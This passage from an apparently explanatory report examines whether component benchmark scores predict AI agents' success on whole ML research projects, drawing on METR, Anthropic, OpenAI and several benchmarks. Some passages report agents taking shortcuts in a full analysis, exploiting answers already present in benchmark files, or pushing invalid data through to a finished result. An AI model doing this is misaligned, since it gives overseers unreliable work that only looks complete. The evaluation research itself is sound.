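| Reducing alignment failures | Yes | Methods that people devised in up to eight hours | The agents' best methods won |
| InnovationEval | Yes | A successful published method | 15% to 35% of its gain |
| FrontierML | Only with measures it devised | The benchmark's high-performance level | No model reached it |
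| Shadow evaluations | Only through AI reviewers | Acceptance at a leading conference | Two rejections |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | No supplied measure of research quality | Acceptance at a workshop | One of three papers passed |

The agents did badly on InnovationEval even though it had a clear metric. One difference is that its standard was higher. SDPO came from a research project that people published because it worked, and matching it is much harder than beating what a researcher can devise in a day. InnovationEval also required something new that beat a strong method, while the alignment agents could succeed with any combination of data and training methods that reduced a known failure. The AI Scientist-v2 result fits this too, since it succeeded without a reliable score when the standard was lower. These projects differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much each difference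 matters.

The length of a project is probably not the main obstacle. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, agents matched experts on short, well-defined tasks but fell behind over longer periods. Yet Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent in a similar setup had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own. Building an app takes many steps, but the developer can usually tell whether each one works. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, including in making AI systems faster.

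The length of a test can still affect which agent does best. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* (2026) describes a research benchmark in which Astra took an early lead, but Fable overtook it near the end. A company that compared the two on a shorter version of the test would have picked Astra, even though Fable did better on the full version.

The mathematics project has a clear final score, which makes it more like the alignment work than the shadow evaluations. But a score can replace judgement only if the agent can check it often, and this agent will rarely see it because the team has the budget for only one or two large training runs. Before those runs, the agent has to rely on proxy runs and its own checks, and judge whether to trust them.

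### Dividing the work among several agents

Developers might hope to supply the missing abilities by adding agents, such as a planner to choose the direction and a critic to catch mistakes. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a study presented at the ICML 2026 conference, tested this idea on 100 Kaggle competitions. The researchers built one agent whose features they could switch on and off separately, and ran it about 4,000 times. Because the models might have seen some competitions in training, they also tested the agent on 25 that were still running.

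The most useful feature by far was letting the agent run its code, look at the result and revise, which mostly helped it recover from bugs in its first draft. Memory and planning made almost no difference. According to the study's abstract, dividing the work among several agents with fixed roles hurt as often as it helped. But the study's summary for general readers describes such teams as consistently worse than a single agent because of the extra work of coordinating them.

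Zou and colleagues compared six research agents on FML-bench and likewise found that a more complicated strategy did not guarantee a better result. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues told their agents not to start writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still settled on an approach too soon.

*YouRA* (2026) reports a different result for whole research projects. It tested a complete research system with one part removed at a time, using three Claude models on ten tasks. Research quality fell significantly without the procedure for redesigning or restarting a failed project. It also fell without the lasting record of the project's state, or without the separate controller that oversees the work. The scores came from four judges and apply to one system, so they don't show that every project needs these parts.

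The two studies are compatible if Kaggle competitions require less coordination than research projects. A competition supplies the goal, the data and the metric, so an agent has little reason to restart from a different question and few early decisions to remember. It can do well by repeatedly correcting its latest draft. The Opus agents in the shadow evaluations also made local corrections, such as rerunning experiments and adding checks, but they never reconsidered their approach.

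## People in the workflow: from task results to the pace of a laboratory

The Opus agents in the shadow evaluations had only AI reviewers to question their approach. In a company, a researcher could have read an early draft and told the agent to start again. Component scores may therefore predict how much faster a team will work with an agent's help, even if they don't predict whether the agent can finish a project alone.

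### What a supervisor adds

In the earlier invented example, an agent that was perfect within each stage but never corrected an early decision completed 35% of its projects, and a less exact agent that corrected most of its wrong decisions completed 72%. Suppose a researcher supervises both and catches 95% of the wrong decisions that each agent leaves uncorrected. The first agent then completes 95% of its projects and the second 88%. Component tests, which ranked the agents in the wrong order for working alone, now rank them correctly because the researcher makes the corrections that the tests don't measure.

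Supervision takes time, however. Suppose a researcher needs H hours to do a task without help. With an agent, the researcher spends b hours explaining the task and checking the result, and does the whole task personally if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability q, then on average

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{H}{b+(1-q)H}$$

If a task takes a researcher eight hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes two, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast. An agent that always succeeds makes the researcher four times as fast, and after that only shorter explanations and checks would help. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time saves nothing. Running more agents at once doesn't remove the limit, because a researcher who spends two hours on each task can finish at most four in an eight-hour day.

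Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case where this division of work went well. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. Tracing a failure to its cause is a coordination ability, but the engineer had already decided what to investigate, and it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed.

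Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and showed models only the work up to each moment. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%.

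If strong choices make up more than about a third of a researcher's decisions, these rates imply that the researcher would still make the better choice more often than Claude overall. But a researcher who suspects a session has gone wrong could benefit from asking Claude. The result is thus better evidence that Claude can advise a researcher than that it can direct a project alone.

### The research intern and the share of work that Claude leads

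In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If the agents succeeded at a hypothetical 80% of such tasks, they finished fewer than 40% of them without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents might have completed more of the tasks alone. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain.

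OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that works for eight hours on an experiment nobody uses still adds a full agent-workday. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but a decision that changes a whole project may take only a sentence.

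Anthropic's measure of success is stricter in one respect, because it counts a Claude Code session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the user's task without needing corrections. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and engineers may hand over mainly the tasks they expect Claude to manage. A forecaster therefore can't infer from this rate how often Claude would complete a randomly chosen research project.

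Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research work that AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

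Both companies report on themselves and decide what to count. OpenAI defined what counts as an intern, set the deadline and measured its own success. Anthropic applied Epoch's scale to its own Slack messages and other internal records. An outside evaluator using the same records might rate the tasks differently.

A rise in the share of work that AI leads also doesn't translate directly into a faster company. If 26% of the working time disappeared and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people still have to supervise the tasks it leads.

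### From 52× on one task to less than 2× for a company

The gap between task results and company-wide progress is especially large at Anthropic. The company asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. Yet Anthropic's September 2026 system card for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research and development. thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card put the increase in that pace at 1.5× or more.

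The 52× figure compares the running times of one small program before and after Claude rewrote it. It depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4× on the same task, but could exceed that with more time. The comparison between models is more informative, since each started from the same kind of task with the same fixed goal.

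The system card's finding is about how much faster Anthropic makes progress with AI than without it. That pace also depends on choosing experiments, waiting for GPUs and deciding which results to trust. By Amdahl's law, if engineers spent 5% of a development cycle speeding up training code, an agent that did this work instantly would shorten the cycle by only 5%, apart from any computing time the faster code saved.

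METR published more recent evidence on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate and a set of staff estimates, which the table lists beside Anthropic's earlier figures.

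| Evidence | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training-code task, April 2026 | About 52× | Speed of one small program |
| Merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Amount of code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | About 4× | Researchers' estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview |
| Staff polls and interviews, October 2026 | About 12× | Staff members' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model |
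| METR's estimate, October 2026 | 1.9× | How fast Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks, compared with the period before October 2025 |

METR considered the October staff polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered them quickly, and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below the 4× its 130 respondents typically reported, partly because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

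Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers what would happen if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and reviewing the code. If each line still requires as much of this other work as before, the engineer can at most double the amount of code, even if writing it takes no time. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work originally took no more than an eighth of the week. Otherwise, AI must also have sped up the other work, or engineers must now do less of it per line.

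### More code and fewer extra releases

In a field study of software development, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests, the proposed changes programmers submit for review, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. In another, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Because the 180% is a maximum, the ratio of the two increases doesn't show how much coding went into a typical release. Still, the results suggest that a large increase in an early stage of software work can produce a much smaller increase in finished products.

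The comparison with machine learning is closest for work such as building the training and serving stack, where people also have to review code and combine it with other code. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. It now has Claude review proposed changes too. A retrospective analysis by Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for other checks to catch.

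Experiments differ from ordinary software work because they also depend on computing capacity. If the mathematics team's training run takes three weeks, writing the code in an hour instead of a day hardly changes when the team gets its result. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's available compute had also grown considerably since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

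Machine-learning teams have the advantage of being able to score many results automatically, whereas a person may have to decide whether customers will want a new app feature. The 30% rise in releases therefore isn't a forecast for an AI company. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of progress, because developers may use the time they save to put more into each release.

### Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace

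Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The training-code task can't measure that pace, because it depends on the whole company. Anthropic has instead combined model comparisons, staff estimates and trends in benchmark scores, and during 2026 it has changed how much weight it gives each.

Test results carry the most weight when a new model is weaker than one that Anthropic has already assessed. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it similarly judged in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These comparisons need only a ranking prediction, but they carry over any mistake in the assessment of the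 stronger model. They also miss any increase in pace from staff learning to use existing models better.

Anthropic has no such comparison for its strongest models. Its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, used a staff survey as part of its case. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such questions. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace a researcher could still help the company double its pace of research.

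By autumn, the main evidence was the trend in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the increase, and Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of it. If AI use did account for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The ends of the interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so the data are compatible with AI having doubled the pace or raised it by much less.

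In this calculation, the benchmark scores measure what the company produces. A forecaster doesn't have to assume that an agent with a high score could do research alone, because the calculation depends on how quickly the scores of successive models rise. But METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger.

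In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR applied its evidence to Anthropic's earlier decision. It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

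Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from a filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns the company's expected progress, while the system card concerns a single model.

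The decision also does not mean that Claude can carry out the company's research alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusions. METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that AI development could by default accelerate further.

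Outsiders can't fully check how METR or Anthropic weighed the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the information that METR had found most useful for its conclusions about risk, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

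## Which studies would show whether small tests predict

Forecasts of whole projects would need less guesswork if more studies tested the same agents on both small tasks and complete workflows. Researchers can do this in several ways, listed below roughly from the weakest evidence about prediction to the strongest, though each addresses a slightly different question.

### Correlating scores across agents

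The simplest study gives several agents a set of component tasks and a set of workflows, then checks whether the two rankings agree. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) did this in computational materials science, with 94 single tasks and eight workflows. Across seven models, performance on the single tasks predicted how the models ranked on the workflows. A typical model used about 75 core-hours (one processor core running for an hour) for all the single tasks, compared with about 3,300 for 24 workflow runs.

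This is direct evidence for ranking predictions, but seven models is a small sample. With seven agents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided), meaning that unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, less than one time in twenty. With twenty agents, 0.45 is enough. A study of seven agents would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.6, which is strong enough to make a test useful to a company choosing an agent.

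Running each agent more often makes its score more precise but doesn't add agents. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes 756 runs on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, but the runs came from only seven models. A correlation between those models' scores and another outcome would have seven data points.

A correlation also doesn't show what an agent will find difficult. In *CompMat-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on single tasks with reduced instructions, and on workflows with full instructions, as it did on single tasks with full instructions. Its pass rate fell, by 13 points, only on workflows with reduced instructions, where it had to plan the calculation itself. Testing long tasks and reduced instructions separately would not have revealed this drop.

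### Does the test add anything to a general score?

Better models tend to do better at everything, so a component test could predict workflow success without measuring anything specific to the workflow. A stricter study would test whether component scores improve predictions that already account for each agent's general ability, as measured by, for example, an index of many benchmarks.

One way to check is a partial correlation. If C is the component score, W the workflow score and G the general score, the correlation between C and W that remains after accounting for G is

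$$r_{CW\cdot G}=\frac{r_{CW}-r_{CG}\,r_{GW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CG}^2)(1-r_{GW}^2)}}$$

Suppose kernel scores correlate at 0.80 with success on the mathematics project, and the general score correlates at 0.85 with project success and 0.90 with kernel scores. The partial correlation between kernel scores and project success, controlling for the general score, is then only 0.15, so the kernel test adds very little to the general score's prediction. If the kernel and general scores correlated at 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.69.

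Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.15 from zero would take about 170 agents, far more than most evaluators could afford to run through whole projects. A more practical approach is to hold the model fixed and vary the software around it. The position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine agents that all run Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, range from 58.0% to 79.8%. A general score for Opus 4.6 gives the same forecast for all nine, so component tests of the complete agents would add information if they could predict which agents finish more projects.

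### Testing the same agent on the stages and the whole

A ranking doesn't say how often an agent will finish a project. For that, an evaluator can test an agent on each stage separately and then on the whole workflow, with the same software and grading rules. Suppose an agent attempts the four stages of the mathematics project with good inputs each time, and its success rates (invented, like the others in this example) are as follows:

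| Stage | Success alone |
|---|---|
| Training and serving stack | 90% |
| Dataset | 90% |
| Training run | 80% |
| Evaluation | 90% |

The product rule forecasts that the agent will complete 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 58%, of projects. The agent then attempts the whole project 100 times, building each stage on its own earlier output, and succeeds 30 times. The standard error of that 30%, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

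$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}}\approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. The forecast is uncertain too. If each stage rate came from 50 attempts, the forecast has a standard error of 6.3 points. The gap of 28 points is still 3.6 times the combined standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ten complete runs would not have been enough. Three successes in ten give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%, which includes the forecast.

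Models can also complete whole tasks more often than the product rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to online services, where later requests depend on earlier ones. The models completed 93% of individual subtasks. At that rate, the product rule predicts that they would complete 23% of 20-subtask chains (0.93^20), but they completed 74%. The figure falls to 61% if it includes trials that the researchers excluded because no model passed them.

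Part of the difference probably comes from averaging over 19 models. If half the models had a 99% success rate per subtask and the other half 87%, the average would be 93%, but the models would complete 44% of the chains overall. Evaluators should therefore make the comparison separately for each agent. Wan and colleagues work at Postman, which sells software for building and testing such services. They generated the tasks artificially, so the result may not carry over to messier projects.

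In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) gave agents 662 subtasks from 97 biology analyses, one at a time in a continuous session. All 14 combinations of model and agent software scored lower on subtasks that built on the agent's own earlier answers. But later subtasks may simply be harder. To tell whether the agents' earlier mistakes lowered their scores, the researchers would have to give agents the same subtasks with correct earlier answers.

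Supplying correct earlier steps can make an agent look much more capable than it is. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026), models with extra training on customer-support conversations got better at choosing the next action when the evaluators supplied a correct history of the conversation. But when the models had to continue from their own earlier actions, none completed a workflow that required tools. Passing the test required exactly the same tool calls as a reference solution, so some valid work may have been rejected.

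### Replacing one stage's output with a correct one

In the mathematics example, the evaluator knows that the agent completes fewer projects than expected but not which step causes the shortfall. To find out, the evaluator can run another 100 projects and replace the agent's dataset with a known good one just before training. Suppose 50 of these projects succeed, 20 more than before. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 7 to 33 percentage points.

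If the agent's datasets had been usable 90% of the time, as its separate test suggested, replacing them would have raised success only from 30% to about 33%. The rise to 50% implies that its own datasets were good enough in only about 60% of projects. Much of the loss therefore occurs before or while the data is passed to training. The agent may have produced data in an awkward format, worked less carefully because it had a whole project to finish, or made a mistake in the stack that affected the data.

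This does not explain the whole gap. With good data, the product rule forecasts 65% success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), but the agent reached only 50%. The replacement might also help by saving the agent time, so the evaluator should give the agent the same remaining time and computing budget in both sets of runs.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a real scientific workflow. The agents had to write software to analyse videos of fruit flies whose nerve cells researchers had controlled with light. The work had seven stages, from tracking the flies to testing statistically whether the light changed how they walked. Agents could reliably do several stages separately, but none passed the final stage when they had to do the whole analysis.

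No agent could track the flies' bodies well enough even as a separate task, so a forecaster would correctly have predicted that the full analysis would fail. But when Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct tracking, the final stage still failed in every trial. Supplying correct outputs for all the earlier stages helped much more. The table gives average scores on the final stage over three trials, with 1.0 as a pass:

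| Inputs to the final stage | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, in the full analysis | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own, with correct body tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Correct outputs from every earlier stage | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Final stage as a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The agents had problems besides bad inputs. Another stage, which located 21 points on each fly's body, could be graded without using the agent's earlier output, but Claude Code's score on it still fell from 1.38 as a separate task to 0.70 in the full analysis, and Codex's fell from 1.36 to 0.25. Both agents also took shortcuts in the full analysis. Claude Code trained its models for less time, and Codex left out a standard training technique that it had used every time in the separate task. Nearly half of the model files the agents submitted for this stage and the walking classifier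 did not follow the required format. Anyone forecasting from the separate tests would have assumed that the agents would work as carefully in the full analysis.

The study covers one workflow, with two agents in the full analysis and three trials of each, which is too little to estimate how common these failures are. It does show that evaluators should grade each stage during the full run as well as replace its output. FastKernels had found a similar loss by testing GPU kernels both alone and combined, but its parts were pieces of code that were easy to swap.

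### Planting a fault early

Replacing a bad dataset with a correct one shows how much the bad one hurts the result, but not whether the agent would have noticed the problem. To test that, an evaluator can secretly add a mistake early in the project. In the mathematics project, the evaluator might corrupt one in five worked solutions and see whether the agent goes back to check the data after a low final score.

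Half of the runs should contain no planted fault. If an agent rebuilds its dataset in 40 of 100 runs with the fault and in 35 of 100 without it, the agent has barely noticed the fault. The planted fault should also resemble the mistakes that agents make themselves. An agent will notice an empty file more easily than a set of plausible wrong solutions, and it may trust its own work more than files it was given.

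FlowBench, a biology benchmark, plants faults such as truncated or empty data files. If a fault has no valid repair, the agent should stop and report it. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Adam Cribbs, one of the benchmark's developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 correctly stopped in 75% of these cases and never made an unsafe repair. In half of the cases, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed a repair that let the analysis finish on invalid data.

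In a separate part of FlowBench, the models answered questions about finished analyses, and every model declined to answer when the evidence was too weak. Some of these models were far less cautious with a broken data file, so a forecaster who saw only the question results would have badly misjudged them.

FlowBench also separates planning an analysis from choosing the tools for it. Most of the 23 models tested scored near 100% when the instructions named the tools, but all scored between 44% and 57% when they had to choose the tools. Cribbs and his colleague Alina Kurjan scored planning, repair and interpretation separately, so their results do not show how well the three scores together predict performance on a complete analysis. Both work at Entelo Bio, which built the agent software used in the tests.

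Good results on clean data do not show whether agents can handle faulty data. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents complete standard biology pipelines at high rates but check their input files poorly and are easily distracted by irrelevant ones.

Even an agent that learns about a mistake may not be able to fix it. In one version of *OmicsBench*, agents learned when an answer had failed and had up to three attempts. Depending on the agent, the share of subtasks passed rose from 15–24% on the first attempt to 22–34% after three. Shaked and Nagisetty regard the gains from feedback as an upper limit, because an agent can keep changing its answer until one passes. Many failures therefore can't be due only to agents overlooking their mistakes.

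### Publishing the forecast first

An evaluator who already knows how the workflow went can choose component tasks or a combination rule to fit the result. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish a forecast before anyone runs the workflow. The forecast should name the agents, the number of attempts, the rule for combining scores and the standard for success. Comparing it with a second forecast, based only on the agents' general ability, would show whether the component tests improved the prediction.

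The Brier score is a common way to compare such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here fᵢ is the forecast probability of success on run i, and oᵢ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over the 100 runs in the mathematics example, the product-rule forecast of 58% would score 0.29. A forecast of 35% based on general ability would get a better score, 0.21, even though it contained no information about the individual stages.

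One successful forecast for one agent could be luck, so the study would need many agents and several kinds of workflow. Shadow evaluations, which use questions from unpublished papers, would suit this study because neither the agents nor the forecasters could look up the answers. A good record of published forecasts would be the strongest support for using component tests to predict projects. But it would not explain why the forecasts worked, so evaluators would still need replacements and planted faults to judge whether the forecasts will keep working for new agents.

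*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides scores that could support such a forecast. It tests whether agents can operate 97 kinds of web-page component, such as date pickers and sliders, through 2,910 short tasks. The best result is 95.2%. Guan and colleagues multiply success rates to estimate that an agent that is 80% reliable on each of five necessary components would complete about 33% of workflows. They leave the link between their scores and workflow success to future work.

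To forecast how an agent will perform in a workflow, ComponentBench would also have to present pages to the agent the same way the workflow does. Given a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.5%. With only the screenshot, GPT-5 mini fell to 48.9%, while GPT-5.4 scored 83.8%. A company could therefore pick the wrong model if the component test used a different interface from its own workflow.

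### The case for testing parts anyway

Gorinova and colleagues argue that developers need component tests even if whole-workflow tests are more realistic. A complete run can take hours, and if it fails, developers can't tell from the score whether the model, its instructions, its tools or the checks on its work caused the problem. Software engineers already use unit tests for individual parts and integration tests for parts working together, and the paper recommends the same combination for agents. Its authors work at Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, but their argument does not depend on Tessl's products.

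The mathematics team needs to combine component tests with the replacement experiment to learn what to fix. A project success rate of 30% gives them little idea, and the stage scores alone are misleading because they make training look like the weakest stage. Raising training's success rate from 80% to 90% would lift project success only to about 34% if nothing else changed, whereas improving the data before the hand-off could lift it to 50%.

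Component tests remain useful even after agents pass almost every task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. Once agents could reach the end of most tasks, the researchers were able to examine their records and find 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer already present in the files. Even after the researchers corrected the benchmark, the best agents scored between 97% and 100%. These scores are too close together to rank the agents or predict which will do better on a larger project.

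Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two kinds of agent software, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so it had different weaknesses in each despite the same average. Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a long project, such an agent would have trouble deciding which of its results to recheck.

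The researchers then ran a randomised experiment, described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, to measure how much an agent helped people with the same kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, a difference that benchmark accuracy does not measure. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions (76%) without human help, although it had scored 97.4% on the corrected benchmark. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the experiment used different papers and some of them may have been impossible to reproduce.

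### Questions for a claim based on component scores

Suppose a company says that its agent passes 92% of component tasks and can therefore run machine-learning projects with little supervision. A reader could ask:

- What result does the company predict? "Little supervision" could mean one check a day or one an hour. A useful claim gives the share of projects that the agent will finish and says what counts as finished.
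- Did the company test the agent that it plans to use? A different model version, set of tools or time limit could change the result considerably.
- Who supplied the inputs? If every task began with clean data and working code, the 92% does not show how the agent handles its own mistakes.
- How many attempts did the agent get? Wan and colleagues found that their 19 models differed by only seven points when one success in five attempts was enough, but by 44 points when all five had to succeed. A project may allow only one attempt at its largest training run.
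- How many complete projects has the agent attempted, and how many agents has the company compared? Three successful demonstrations are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%.
- Would a general capability score have led to the same forecast? If so, the component tests may still help engineers find faults, but they are not separate evidence that the agent can run a project.
- Did the company publish its forecast before it saw the results? If it chose the tasks or the definition of success afterwards, the reader should wait for a new set of projects.
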